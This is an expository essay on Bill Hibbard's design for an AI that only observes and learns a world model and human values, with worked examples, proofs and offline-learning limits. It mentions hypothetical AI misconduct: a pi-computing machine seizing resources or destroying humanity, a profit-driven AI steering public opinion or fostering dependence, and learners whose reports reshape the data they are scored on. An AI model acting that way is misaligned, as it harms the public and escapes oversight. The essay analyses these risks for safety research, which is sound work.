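# Learning a Model of the World and of Human Values by Observation Alone

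## What it means to learn without acting

Learning by observation means learning from a record that the learner did not help create. The learner finds regularities in what happened and builds a model that predicts what comes next, without ever acting to see what follows. Historians learn this way, and so do people who follow a sport they have never played. In artificial intelligence, learning by observation also has a use as a safety measure. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that a powerful AI system should begin with no power to act. It would watch people and their surroundings, then report a model of what it had seen, including what each person values. Only then would a second system act on that model.

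Small children learn both by watching and by doing. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) collects examples of both from developmental psychology. At six months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months, just from looking, they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their sensitivity to monkey faces. They learn to walk by trying, and they roll, crawl and wobble rather than start by copying the adult gait. According to the paper, learning by observation alone copes well with huge amounts of data, but a system that only watches has no built-in way to decide what to look at next and struggles to tell correlation from causation.

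### The loop and its record

Researchers usually describe an acting system as an *agent* in a loop with its *environment*. At each regular time step, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation. For example, the agent might be a small assistant on a kitchen shelf, with a camera and a microphone. Once a minute, it switches on the hall light, starts the kettle, speaks a reminder, or does nothing, and then receives the next minute of sound and pictures. The family, the kettle, the weather and the school bus belong to the environment, and the camera captures only part of it. The time-ordered record of actions and observations is the *interaction history*.

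A *world model* is a program or probability distribution that predicts observations from past observations and actions. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as ρ(h), a probability for every possible history h. Predictions follow by division:

ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / Σ ρ(hao′)

The probability of observation o after history h and action a is the probability of h followed by a and then o, divided by the total probability of h followed by a and then any observation. The kitchen model might give a 70% chance that the teenage daughter comes downstairs by 7:15 if the assistant speaks a reminder at 7:10, and a 40% chance if it stays silent.

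To rank one morning above another, an agent with a world model also needs a *utility function*, which assigns a number to a whole history according to how good it is. Engineers more often use a *reward function*, which assigns a number to a single situation and action, and build agents that seek a high sum of these numbers over time. Hibbard treats reward as a special case of utility in which the environment supplies the number along with the observation. The difference matters when the value of an event depends on what came before. For example, a seventh reminder is worse than the first, but a function that scores only the present minute can reflect this only if someone has included a count of reminders in the description of the situation.

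A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. With a world model ρ and a utility function u in hand, an agent can calculate one:

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max v(ha)

The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a history is its own utility plus the value of the best next action, multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1 so that later benefits count for a little less. Each formula uses the other, so the calculation continues minute by minute into the future. Hibbard compares it to a giant game of chess in which the agent and environment take turns.

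An *acting agent* uses a world model in this way to choose actions in the real environment. An *observing agent* receives an interaction history, chooses none of the actions in it, and outputs a world model, so it needs only ρ. Because an observing agent doesn't act, the action slots in its history either contain someone else's actions or stay empty, and what it can learn depends heavily on which of these is the case.

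### Footage, choices and experiments

Suppose first that the slots stay empty, so the assistant is just a camera and its record is bare footage of the kitchen. It can still learn a lot from this footage, such as that steam follows the click of the kettle and that quarrels follow late starts. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video model this way in *V-JEPA 2*, using more than a million hours of internet video, which shows one state of the world after another with no separate record of anyone's actions. Footage alone doesn't let a model predict what would happen if a robot arm moved left instead of right. To plan the arm's movements, they had to add a little under 62 hours of robot recordings in which the model had access to the arm's actions.

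A record of people's own choices is richer. The assistant still does nothing, but a log records who opened the blinds, when, and what happened next. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call this regime "see", as opposed to "do", in which the learner receives the trajectories of another agent, such as a human demonstrator, following their own policy. The other agent can also be a machine. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes a "passive agent" that trains entirely on an active agent's stored experience and never interacts with the environment. Such a log can mislead because people act for reasons. If the father opens his daughter's blinds on exam days, when she would get up early anyway, the log will show open blinds and early rising together whether or not the blinds help wake her.

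If the family instead flips a coin every evening to decide about the blinds, the assistant watches exactly as before, but its record becomes a record of experiments. Over many weeks, exam days fall about equally on heads and tails, so a lasting difference in rising times comes from the blinds. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, compare this kind of learner to someone trying to become a scientist by reading a textbook of past experiments. They trained an agent purely to imitate an expert that first manipulated each variable in a small artificial system and then used what it had found to reach a goal. In new systems, the agent found causal links that never occurred in the training data and used them almost optimally, but only because the experimenters let it intervene at that point. A learner that must never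 act can still learn from the results of others' experiments, but it can't run its own.

A learner can also learn less from watching an experiment than from running one. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) used a design from studies of human learning to show the language model GPT-4o data from interventions without letting it choose them. GPT-4o did worse on all three types of hidden system in the test than when it chose its own interventions. The watching condition also left out the written analysis used to choose the interventions, which may explain some of the deficit.

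Sources disagree about how much of this counts as observational. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) calls data observational when the learner does not control the action it is trying to learn about, which includes the coin-flip log. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange, 2025) reserves the word for information collected passively, without intervention or manipulation, which excludes the log because using a coin to decide about the blinds is a manipulation. "Observation alone" can therefore be a mild restriction or a severe one. A ban on acting restricts only the learner. Whether anyone else runs experiments while it watches is a separate decision, and for some purposes the more important one.

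### From a record to a model

In the theory behind Hibbard's design, a learner uses Bayes' rule to get a world model from any of these records. Each candidate model is a computer program that takes in actions and gives probabilities for observations. The learner starts with a *prior*, its degree of belief in each program before any data arrive. It then calculates the *likelihood*, the probability that each program gives to the actual record. It multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one across all programs. This gives the *posterior*, its degree of belief in each program after seeing the data.

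Shorter programs get a higher prior. In the version in Hibbard's book, a program of n bits gets a prior of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves it. Suppose a record of whether the kettle was on before seven is yes, no, yes for the first three mornings. A program that gives "yes" an 80% chance every morning has a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that lists the three answers has a likelihood of 1. But if the list is three or more bits longer, its prior is at least eight times smaller, so it is less probable overall despite its perfect fit.

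Longer records strongly favor the rule. After a hundred mornings with eighty yeses, the list needs about 100 bits to store the answers. The 80% rule is the same length as before, and its imperfect fit adds the equivalent of about 72 bits. Leaving aside the fixed parts of the two programs, the rule is ahead by about 28 bits, which corresponds to odds of more than 200 million to one. The rule also predicts the next morning's answer, for which the list has no entry.

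The traditional reason for preferring short programs is Occam's razor. Hibbard gives a more concrete one. A program gets shorter when it works out the logic common to many observations once and reuses it, so a search for short programs is in effect a search for scientific laws. He also cites a principle of Epicurus, that one should keep every explanation that is consistent with the evidence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined this principle with the preference for short programs in a theoretical agent that keeps all the programs that fit and gives the short ones more weight. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which works towards a practical version, likewise keeps a mixture of models, each weighted by its posterior probability, instead of selecting one.

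Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because no procedure can tell in general whether a given program will ever finish running. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, which is set by the choice of reference machine. Hibbard showed that for one proposed measure of intelligence, which weights environments by how short a program can generate them, a suitable choice of machine lets any single environment determine nearly the whole score. For prediction, the choice matters less as the record grows, but a short record may not be enough to overcome its effect.

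### What a perfect learner might still not know

In theory, an observing agent with unlimited computing power and a very long record can learn to predict well. Ray Solomonoff, who invented this way of predicting, also showed that its posterior predictions converge to the true probabilities of the environment, the central result that *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* summarises. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the condition for this, which is that the observations come from a source whose probabilities a program can compute. This guarantee is strong, but it applies only to the sequence that really unfolds. It does not extend to mornings that never happened, such as those on which the silent assistant would have spoken. A record's *coverage* is how far it contains the situations and actions that matter to a later decision, and a long record does not ensure good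 coverage.

A record of observations usually does not determine what a new action would cause. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish what an observation reveals about the state of the world from what an action would do, such as whether braking hard will avoid an accident. They argue that several decision models can fit the same data and yet imply different actions, so the data typically do not determine the best policy. The difficulty comes from *hidden common causes*, unrecorded influences on both the action and the outcome, like the exam in the story of the blinds. An *intervention* sets the action from outside, as the coin did, so that its usual causes no longer decide it. Lampinen and colleagues note that observations alone are enough to recover the causal structure in a few cases, though generally not.

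The record may not determine what each person values. The daughter skips breakfast. She may dislike it, she may prefer ten more minutes of sleep, or she may want breakfast badly but mismanage her mornings every day. A model that predicts the skipped breakfast without error is compatible with all three explanations. Researchers call a quantity *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. If the daughter's values are not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not determine them, even if the model predicts her behaviour perfectly.

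### Why forbid the learner to act

A ban on acting therefore seems to be a serious limitation. The argument for accepting it starts from the fact that people are bad at stating what they value. Hibbard relies on a survey of the psychological literature by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, which includes an experiment where men chose the more attractive of two photographs of women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had turned down, and many of the men explained why they had preferred it. If people can give reasons for choices they never made, a list of values they write down for a machine deserves little trust.

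Hibbard proposes instead that AI learn human values statistically, from large amounts of behaviour. He compares this to machine translation, where programs that learned from samples of real language use did better than rules written by expert linguists. Human values have at least as many special cases as language, so he expects that learning them accurately will take a very capable system. But a system that capable should not act before it has learned the values accurately. He imagines a company whose AI talks with everybody through personal electronic companions and is instructed to maximise profits. The AI learns a model of society too intricate for any human to check, and it may steer public opinion or make its users dependent on it without anyone intending harm.

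Hibbard describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which learning human values requires powerful AI, and safe AI requires knowledge of human values. Neither claim is proven. The first rests largely on a comparison with translation, and if a modest system could learn human values well enough, the problem would not arise. The second concerns systems that act, since a powerful learner that is ignorant of human values endangers people through its actions. Hibbard therefore has an observing agent learn the model, including human values, while many separate and limited AI systems, called *surrogates*, supply the actions required for its history.

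## Hibbard's observing agent

A complete agent in Hibbard's framework needs formulas for learning a world model, predicting with it, valuing histories and choosing actions. His observing agent, which he writes as π_model, has only the first. It takes a finished interaction history h and outputs a single program:

λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) φ(q)

Here φ(q) is the prior of a candidate program q, P(h | q) is its likelihood, or fit to the record, and "argmax" means the q for which their product is largest. The output λ(h) is the program with the highest posterior probability given the record.

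Hibbard's paper on the design won a prize for the best safety paper at a 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence, but most people then forgot it, as he admits in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019). He wrote that note after reading Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which machines likewise start out uncertain about people's preferences and learn them from behaviour. He also acknowledged that his paper was weak in citing none of the existing research on algorithms that infer goals from behaviour.

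### Scoring a program

Hibbard's candidates are all *finite stochastic loop programs*. Each has a fixed amount of memory and can draw random numbers. Its functions never call themselves, and it fixes the number of rounds in every loop before the loop begins. Every candidate therefore finishes running, which removes the obstacle that rules out the full calculation over all programs. Hibbard argues from physics that the restriction does not limit what the agent can model. By one calculation, the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, so a program with enough finite memory could in principle model all of it.

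In his version of the kettle example, the history is (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1), where the letters are actions and the numbers are observations. A simple program that gives observation 1 an 80% chance, whatever the action, again has a fit of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The actions add no factors because a candidate has to predict only the observations.

Hibbard also scores a program with a hidden state, which doesn't appear in the record and might represent a person's mood. The program starts in state s0 and can produce the three observations by two routes. Staying in s0 until the last step has probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024. Moving to s1 after the first action and returning to s0 after the second has probability 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2. The routes are mutually exclusive, so the program's fit is the sum of their probabilities, 0.224, which is higher than the simple program's 0.128.

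Ranking the programs also requires their lengths. Suppose that the simple program takes 10 bits, a lookup table of the three observations takes 20, and the program with a mood takes, generously, only 11.

| Program | Assumed length | Fit to the record | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 80% rule | 10 bits | 0.128 | 1/1,024 | 0.000125 |
| Two-state program | 11 bits | 0.224 | 1/2,048 | 0.000109 |
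| Lookup table | 20 bits | 1 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.00000095 |

The simple program beats the lookup table by about 131 to 1, although the table fits perfectly. It also narrowly beats the two-state program, because three observations don't provide enough evidence to outweigh even the one extra bit used to describe mood. If every further three observations favoured the two-state program by the same ratio of 1.75 to 1, it would be ahead by the sixth observation. Even if it were ten bits longer than the simple program, it would be ahead by the thirty-ninth.

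With a record this short, these margins depend mostly on the choice of prior, which is a convention. In the 2012 paper, Hibbard gave a program of n bits a prior of 4⁻ⁿ instead of 2⁻ⁿ because of how he encoded the programs. With that prior, the odds favor the simple program over the lookup table by about 134,000 to 1.

### A search that ends

Hibbard proves that a computer can find λ(h) in a finite time. The proof needs only a lookup table that lists the observations in order. Such a table fits any record perfectly, so if it is n bits long, the product of its fit and prior is 1 × 2⁻ⁿ. Any longer program has a smaller prior, and since no fit can exceed 1, its product is smaller too. λ(h) is therefore no longer than the table. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each finishes running, so a computer can score them all and keep the best.

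With a 20-bit table, the computer can easily check all of the about two million strings of bits. But the table has to store the whole record, so it grows with every observation. Each yes-or-no observation adds about a bit to the table and doubles the number of strings. If the kitchen assistant records one yes or no each minute, a day adds 1,440 bits and multiplies the number of strings by a 434-digit number. Hibbard therefore describes his agent as finitely computable but not practically computable.

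Real systems would have to approximate. To help them, Hibbard suggests building functions for known physical, biological, economic and social processes into the programming language. Only the call to such a function counts toward a program's length, not the function's definition, so explanations that use it are shorter. This is risky when modeling people. If the designers build in an economist's model of rational choice, explaining the daughter's skipped breakfast as a rational choice will take fewer bits than explaining it as a muddled one, whichever is true.

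### The surrogates

Each step of the history includes an action. Hibbard wants the record to contain actions by an AI because a program learned from footage alone would have no input for an action such as a spoken reminder, so it couldn't help an acting agent decide later whether to give one. For safety, he doesn't let the observing agent supply these actions.

Hibbard instead proposes a large population of surrogates, one for each person the system will model. Each surrogate communicates with its own person, in ordinary language and visually, but never with another surrogate. The observing agent records all of these exchanges, and people's interactions with one another and with physical objects, for a period its designers choose.

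Hibbard limits each surrogate to one person so that it can't learn who influences whom across a whole society. That knowledge makes the AI dangerous in his story of the company with electronic companions, and he argues that a surrogate without it can't pose the same threat. Only the observing agent combines all the conversations, and it can't act.

This separation of knowledge from power is the best idea in the design, but the surrogates are less isolated than they look. The father and daughter talk to each other and each talks to a surrogate, so information can pass from one surrogate to the other through the family. A system that can hold a conversation probably has a good deal of general knowledge about society before it first talks to its person. And if every surrogate has the same design, a flaw in that design will affect everyone at once, even if the surrogates never communicate. For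 example, a million surrogates with the same slight bias towards encouraging people to stay at home could change society, even though none of them has a model of it.

In the 2012 paper, Hibbard describes the surrogates as "safe, human-level" AI agents. The design is supposed to solve the chicken-and-egg problem, but it starts by having such an agent talk with each person, which assumes the agent is safe before any system has learned what people value. The book allows that surrogates may have utility functions of their own but doesn't specify them.

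A defender could reply that the surrogates face an easier problem, because a system that only talks, and only to one person, might manage with a rough grasp of human values, while a system that runs much of the world would need a precise one. The reply is plausible, and it would make the design worthwhile even if the surrogates were only fairly safe. But the case for the design would then depend partly on showing that the surrogates are safe enough, and none of Hibbard's propositions is about them.

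### The proof of accurate reporting

Hibbard gives a proof about the observing agent itself, meant to exclude *unintended instrumental actions*, which are steps that no designer asked for but that would help with almost any goal. His example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a machine built only to compute pi that might destroy humanity to remove a threat to itself or to get more computing power.

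In Proposition 7.1 of the book, Hibbard claims that π_model will report λ(h) accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions. The agent has no utility function or list of actions, so he treats the product P(h | q) φ(q) as an implicit utility function and the report as an implicit action. The product depends only on the record and the program. The record is complete before the search begins, so the report can't alter it, and a false report can't raise the product. The record might reveal how people plan to use the model, but π_model lacks the formulas for making predictions, so it doesn't predict the effects of its report.

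In the 2012 paper, Hibbard concedes that the result may look obvious but argues that it is worth proving because unintended behaviours are subtle. His caution is justified, since a small change to the design could introduce such a behaviour. If the designers scored the system on how well its report predicted the following year, a report that made people more predictable could score better than an honest one. Hibbard avoids this by scoring programs only against the past, which the report cannot affect.

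The protection lasts only as long as the system's output cannot affect the record. If the system publishes provisional models while the cameras are still running, people may read them and change their behaviour, and the later part of the record will contain those changes. The provisional models would then have helped shape the history that determines the final score.

Relearning lets the use of a model affect later records in the same way, and Hibbard's second stage requires relearning. Because people's values change, he wants the acting agent to learn a new model periodically, perhaps at every time step. By then the history includes the effects of using the previous model. Each calculation still takes its record as given, so a literal argmax would not exploit this connection. But suppose engineers run several approximate learners for years and keep whichever one scores best. A learner whose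 reports happened to make people more alike would have simpler records to explain, so engineers would tend to keep it without intending that effect.

The proof also concerns an exact search, which nobody can run. An approximate learner must choose where to search and when to stop. If engineers train it rather than write it line by line, they may not know exactly what it maximises. Elsewhere in the book, Hibbard observes that an agent with limited resources will act to get more computing power if it models the consequences of its own limits. This doesn't apply directly to π_model, which makes no plans because its formula contains none, but engineers would need separate evidence that a practical substitute makes none either.

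Even when every condition holds, "accurately" means only that the agent reports the program it found. If a faulty microphone turns half of the daughter's refusals into agreement, the agent will accurately report a model that overstates how often she agrees.

### A model of everybody

Proposition 7.1 does not cover what people do once they have the model. They would have a program that predicts how each person responds to anything said to them. Reporting this model honestly might be more dangerous than reporting a false one, because a manipulator needs a model that works. The company in Hibbard's story could add an instruction to maximise profits to the finished model, recreating the situation at the start of the story.

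Hibbard shares this worry. In 2012, he wrote that he saw a greater danger in AI as a tool of military and economic competition than in unintended behaviour. In the book, he calls the greatest risks political. He points out that an AI built to serve a few owners would have reason to watch everyone else, because knowing more about other people would help it serve its owners. He proposes that the law treat the designers and managers of advanced AI as representatives of all humanity, and that the public have access to what they do. By 2019, he wanted mandatory standards and suspected that the industry's many voluntary ethics efforts were partly meant to prevent them.

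The watching is also a drawback in itself, even if nobody misuses the result. Hibbard admits that both of his agents are "very intrusive" and that the design clashes with his somewhat libertarian instincts. He finds it hard to imagine how an AI could act on human values without intruding on people. He also expects similar surveillance to arrive anyway, through phones, web searches and cameras. That prediction may be right, but it only weakly supports the design. A phone company that tracks its customers' movements has much less than a continuous record of their conversations, and one intrusion doesn't justify a larger one.

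Hibbard's better argument rests on consent. People would agree to let the system model them, and in return the acting agent would take their values into account. Anyone who disliked this bargain could refuse a surrogate but still let the observing agent watch them. The system would then include their values, perhaps less accurately. Or they could refuse modelling altogether and appear in the record only incidentally, for example while talking to someone else. They would then have no direct influence on the acting agent, and their only protection, as Hibbard says, would be the compassion in other people's values.

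These terms put pressure on people who would rather refuse. If a very powerful system will act on the values it learns, anyone who stays out of the record gives up something like a vote. Refusals would also distort the model, because the people most likely to opt out are those who most distrust surveillance, and the record would then contain too little evidence of how much people value privacy.

### Is the most probable program the true one?

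Suppose the record is complete, the search is exact, everyone has consented, and some finite stochastic loop program q generates the observations. Hibbard says that even then λ(h) will "not necessarily" be q.

A shorter program might make exactly the same predictions as q for every possible history. It would fit the data equally well and have a higher prior, so it would always be chosen over q, however much data there is. This is harmless for prediction, but it matters more if someone wants to infer a person's values from the program's inner workings, because two programs can predict the same behaviour and work quite differently internally.

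A different problem comes from states that the world passes through once and never revisits. Say the grandmother stays with the family for the first twenty mornings of the record. While she is there, the kettle goes on before seven with a probability of 99%, and after she leaves for good, it goes on half the time. Normally, the record of those twenty mornings would show the difference. But suppose, by a rare fluke, the kettle stays off on five of them. A program that gives the kettle a 50% chance throughout now fits those mornings about 11,000 times better than the true program does. It is also shorter, because it has no special rule for the grandmother. From then on, the two programs make identical predictions, so later observations can't reverse its advantage. Hibbard concludes that the probability of selecting the true program need not approach 1 as the record grows.

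He then reduces the infinite set of rivals to a finite one in Proposition 4.2. A rival whose prior is β times that of the true program has at most a β chance of winning, however long the record. Over all possible records of a given length with the same actions, the true program's probabilities add up to 1, and the rival's, once weighted by β, add up to β. The rival wins only on records where its weighted probability is higher than the true program's, so the true program's total probability for those records, which is the chance that the rival wins, is at most β.

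For a rival 20 bits longer than the true program, β is about one in a million. There are many long programs, but the priors of all programs add up to no more than 1, so the combined prior of all but a finite number of them can be made as small as we like. If the true program has 10 bits and the acceptable risk is 1%, we can set aside programs whose priors add up to less than 1/102,400, leaving only a finite number of serious rivals.

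For rivals shorter than the true program, β is greater than 1, so the bound is no help. Proposition 4.3 covers such a rival if some statistic of the record distinguishes it from the true program. The statistic's average must converge to different numbers under the two programs, and its spread must shrink to zero under both. The chance that the rival beats the true program then falls to zero as the record grows.

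For example, suppose the true program puts the kettle on with a probability of 80% each morning, and a rival three bits shorter does so with a probability of 70%. The statistic is the share of mornings with the kettle on. After 10,000 mornings, the halfway point of 75% is at least 10.9 standard deviations from both averages. By a standard inequality, at most 1/L² of a distribution lies L or more standard deviations from its average. Hibbard's bound on the rival's chance of winning is (1 + β)/L². With L = 10.9, this is 9/119, or about 7.6%, and after a million mornings it is below 0.1%. The real chance is far smaller, but the bound is enough to prove that the probability that λ(h) is the true program approaches 1 if every rival on the finite list has a statistic of this kind.

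### Worlds that can't be undone

To find suitable statistics in general, Hibbard counts how often each short stretch of history occurs in the whole record. These frequencies converge if the world has a *unique essential communicating class*. A communicating class is a set of states that can all be reached from one another, and it is essential if the world cannot leave it once inside. If there is only one such class, the world eventually enters it, and the long-run frequencies do not depend on the starting state.

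The method fails when there are two essential classes. For example, the daughter might leave school for either a bakery or a nightclub, with equal probability, and stay there for good. She gets up before six on 90% of days at the bakery and on 30% at the nightclub. The average over all possible histories is 60%, but no single history comes close to it. The spread stays at 30 percentage points however long the record is, so Proposition 4.3 doesn't apply.

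Many changes in real worlds can't be undone, and it is hard to see how anyone could check from a record that only one final class exists. A single human life does meet the condition, because every life ends in death, but this is unhelpful because the long-run frequencies then describe only what happens after death.

Hibbard shows that if all the candidate programs meet the condition, λ(h) will come to behave very similarly to the true program, though it may be a different program. He calls even this result purely theoretical for the real universe, which has far more possible states than it could visit in a trillion years.

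Prediction alone doesn't require the condition that the world forgets how it began. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, studied the same selection rule under the name *minimum description length*, which picks the model with the shortest code for the model and the data together. He proved that if the true model is in a countable class, the selected model's predictions converge to the true ones in a strong sense, with the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinking to zero. This fits the grandmother example, where the wrong program is selected for ever but predicts the kettle correctly from the day she leaves, and would go wrong only if she came back.

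Hibbard prefers a single program to a weighted mixture of all the programs because a computer can find the single program exactly but can only approximate the mixture. However, according to *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, the guaranteed limit on total error is exponentially worse for the single program. If the true program's prior is w, the limit grows with 1/w for the single program and with the logarithm of 1/w for the mixture. These quantities are 1,024 and about 7 for a true program of 10 bits, and about 10³⁰ and 69 for one of 100 bits. These are worst cases, and the two methods perform similarly under some further assumptions, such as when observations are independent and the prior is reasonable.

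The difference also bears on Hibbard's 2019 reply to Russell. Russell advises that a machine should always give some probability to any logically possible preferences, and Hibbard replied that his agent does this through Bayesian logic. The prior does give every program some probability, but once the agent has picked λ(h), it predicts from that program alone. It then gives no probability to anything λ(h) rules out, even if another program that allows it was almost as probable, whereas a mixture of the programs would still give it some.

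### An average over random actions

Hibbard's convergence result also assumes, in effect, that the actions in the record are chosen uniformly at random. This premise is easy to miss in the notation. It enters when he calculates the averages and spreads for Proposition 4.3, where he gives every possible sequence of actions the same weight.

With four options each minute, the kitchen assistant has 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible sequences of choices in an hour. In a typical sequence, it starts the kettle about fifteen times and speaks about fifteen reminders, and a family would soon stop using it. A sensible surrogate would have some reason for acting when it does, as people do, and might speak twice in the hour and do nothing for the other fifty-eight minutes.

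One could redo the mathematics for a surrogate with a fixed policy. If the policy is a finite rule with some randomness, the surrogate and its world still form a system with long-run frequencies, and the same kind of proof should work. But the proof would distinguish only between programs whose predictions differ under that policy.

Two programs might make the same predictions except about the effect of a reminder spoken at three in the morning. In one, the daughter goes back to sleep, and in the other, she stops speaking to her father for a week. If actions were random, about a quarter of the minutes at three o'clock would include a reminder, and the frequencies would soon show which program was right. But a considerate surrogate never speaks at that hour, so both programs fit the record equally well however long the record runs, and λ(h) will be whichever is shorter.

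## Untried actions and hidden causes

The record has a gap in coverage where it contains no examples of an action, such as speaking a reminder at three in the morning, which no considerate surrogate does. Even a record with thousands of examples of an action can mislead if people's reasons for taking it also affected the outcome, as the father's did when he opened the blinds on exam days. In both cases, a model can predict the record perfectly and still give bad advice. The two problems need different remedies, and fixing one may not fix the other.

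### Actions nobody took

Solomonoff's guarantee covers only events that actually happen, and estimates of a policy's value have the same limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that these estimates converge to the true value for the policy an agent follows, even if the agent learns by minimum description length, as Hibbard's does. But the agent does not learn the value of actions it never takes. According to *Exploration Potential* (2016), the model behind these correct estimates need not converge to the truth.

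The two programs differ only in what they predict after a reminder at three in the morning. Under Bayes' rule, every night without one multiplies their weights by the same number, so their ratio stays where the prior put it. If the program in which the daughter goes back to sleep is three bits shorter, it starts out eight times as probable and is still eight times as probable after a century of such nights. A learner that weighed only these two programs would give an 89% chance that she goes back to sleep, and that figure would come entirely from the programming language rather than from evidence about the daughter.

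Observing an action rarely is only a little better than never observing it. A surrogate that spoke at that hour on one night in a thousand would provide an example about every three years. Examples of a whole sequence of actions are much rarer.

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much worse. They studied *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a learner must find a good policy from a fixed log of actions and rewards. In their setting, the environment has S states, which the log records in full, and A actions in each state, and an episode lasts H steps. Whoever produces the log follows one fixed policy, chosen without any knowledge of the environment and depending only on the current state. In every environment of this size, the learner must be likely to find a policy whose expected total reward is within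 ε of the best. They proved that it needs, up to a constant factor, at least

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes.

The proof relies on environments that work like a combination lock. At each step, one action leads onward and the others lead to a dead end, and the main reward comes after the last step. With four actions and ten steps, random choices open the lock about once in a million episodes (4¹⁰). A learner that could choose its own actions would find the right first move, keep it, and go on to the next. If each action always had the same result, this learner would need at most 31 attempts.

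Hibbard's assumption of uniformly random actions gives the best coverage in the worst case. If the logging policy instead takes some action only 1% of the time at each of the ten steps, the factor of 4¹⁰ can rise to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. Starting from a good policy, such as a sensible surrogate's, doesn't help either. Xiao and colleagues show that even when the logging policy is within 2ε of the best, a learner needs exponentially many episodes to halve the gap.

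Logs are still useful. The bound concerns the hardest environments, such as combination locks. In family life, a wrong move can be recovered from on most mornings, and people respond to similar remarks in similar ways, which a learner can exploit. Xiao and colleagues point out that the problem is tractable if either the number of states or the number of steps stays small. For a single choice with no later consequences, watching is about as good as acting. The bound is most worrying for long plans in which every step is unusual, which an acting agent might find if it were much more capable than the surrogates.

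### Pessimism about the unknown

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose a log contains one trial each of a hundred actions, all with a true success rate of 50%. About fifty of them will have succeeded in their only trial, and the agent will choose one of those with great confidence.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) describes this penalty as a bonus with its sign flipped. Learners that can act give the bonus to poorly known actions, because trying one shows them what happens. A learner with a fixed log gets no such information, and whoever follows its advice suffers any bad results.

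*False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out the guarantee. Let U(s, a) be a margin that, with high probability, covers the error in the estimate for every state s and action a. An estimate minus its margin is then a lower bound on the value, and the agent chooses the action with the highest lower bound. Its shortfall from the best policy is at most

Σ 2γᵗ · E[U(s, a)]

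where the average follows the states and actions of the best policy, and γ is the discount. The log therefore doesn't need to cover everything, only what the best policy would do. In the kitchen, a reminder at 7:10 might have an estimated value of 0.7 and a margin of 0.05, which leaves 0.65. A reminder at three in the morning might have an estimate of 0.9, all of it from the prior, and a margin of 1, which leaves −0.1. The agent lets the daughter sleep.

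This is prudent, but the agent still doesn't know what the reminder would do. If the house is on fire at three in the morning, the best policy is to speak, but the margin is still 1 and almost nothing is guaranteed. Silence is an action too, and the record may contain no nights with both a fire and silence. Xiao and colleagues don't expect pessimism to have a major advantage over plain estimates in the worst case.

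The margin also normally shrinks as examples accumulate, so an action with ten thousand examples gets almost no penalty, even if all of them mislead in the same direction.

### One record, two clinics

Suppose a clinic gives half of its patients a drug, and 80% of the treated patients recover, compared with 40% of the untreated. In one model, the drug raises any patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 80%. In the other model, the drug does nothing. Half of the patients have mild cases, which the staff recognise at a glance but don't record, and the staff treat only these patients. With or without the drug, 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover.

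| Share of all patients | The drug works | The drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 40% | 40% |
| Treated, did not recover | 10% | 10% |
| Untreated, recovered | 20% | 20% |
| Untreated, did not recover | 30% | 30% |
| Would recover if everyone took the drug | 80% | 60% |
| Would recover if nobody took the drug | 40% | 60% |

The models give the same values for every line a record can contain and differ only on the two lines a health minister would ask about. If the drug does nothing, treating everyone gives 60%, because it leaves the mix of mild and severe cases unchanged. Records of ten million more patients would show the same four proportions under both models.

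The record does limit the answer somewhat. Treated patients who recovered make up 40% of the total. The untreated half might all have recovered with the drug, or none of them might have, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, treating nobody would give a rate between 20% and 70%. More data of the same kind would make the ends of these ranges more precise but would not narrow the ranges.

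Hibbard's way of scoring programs can settle the question wrongly. His candidate programs take actions as inputs and don't have to model how those actions were chosen. The model of the useless drug therefore becomes a program that predicts 60% recovery whatever the staff do. On a record of 100 patients in the proportions above, the program in which the drug works assigns the record about 5,600 times as much probability, and its lead grows as the record gets longer. If the drug is in fact useless, the learner becomes increasingly certain that it works. The format is sound only if nothing outside the recorded history influences both the action and the outcome.

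Hidden causes can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary disease to which a quarter of people have a natural resistance. A drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors usually prescribe it to patients with a certain symptom, which only resistant patients have. In the record, 74% of those who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The doctors' own choices give 44%, because they usually prescribe the drug to patients it helps. Someone who learned from the record to give the drug to everyone, without learning how the doctors choose, would cause more deaths.

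### The causal hierarchy theorem

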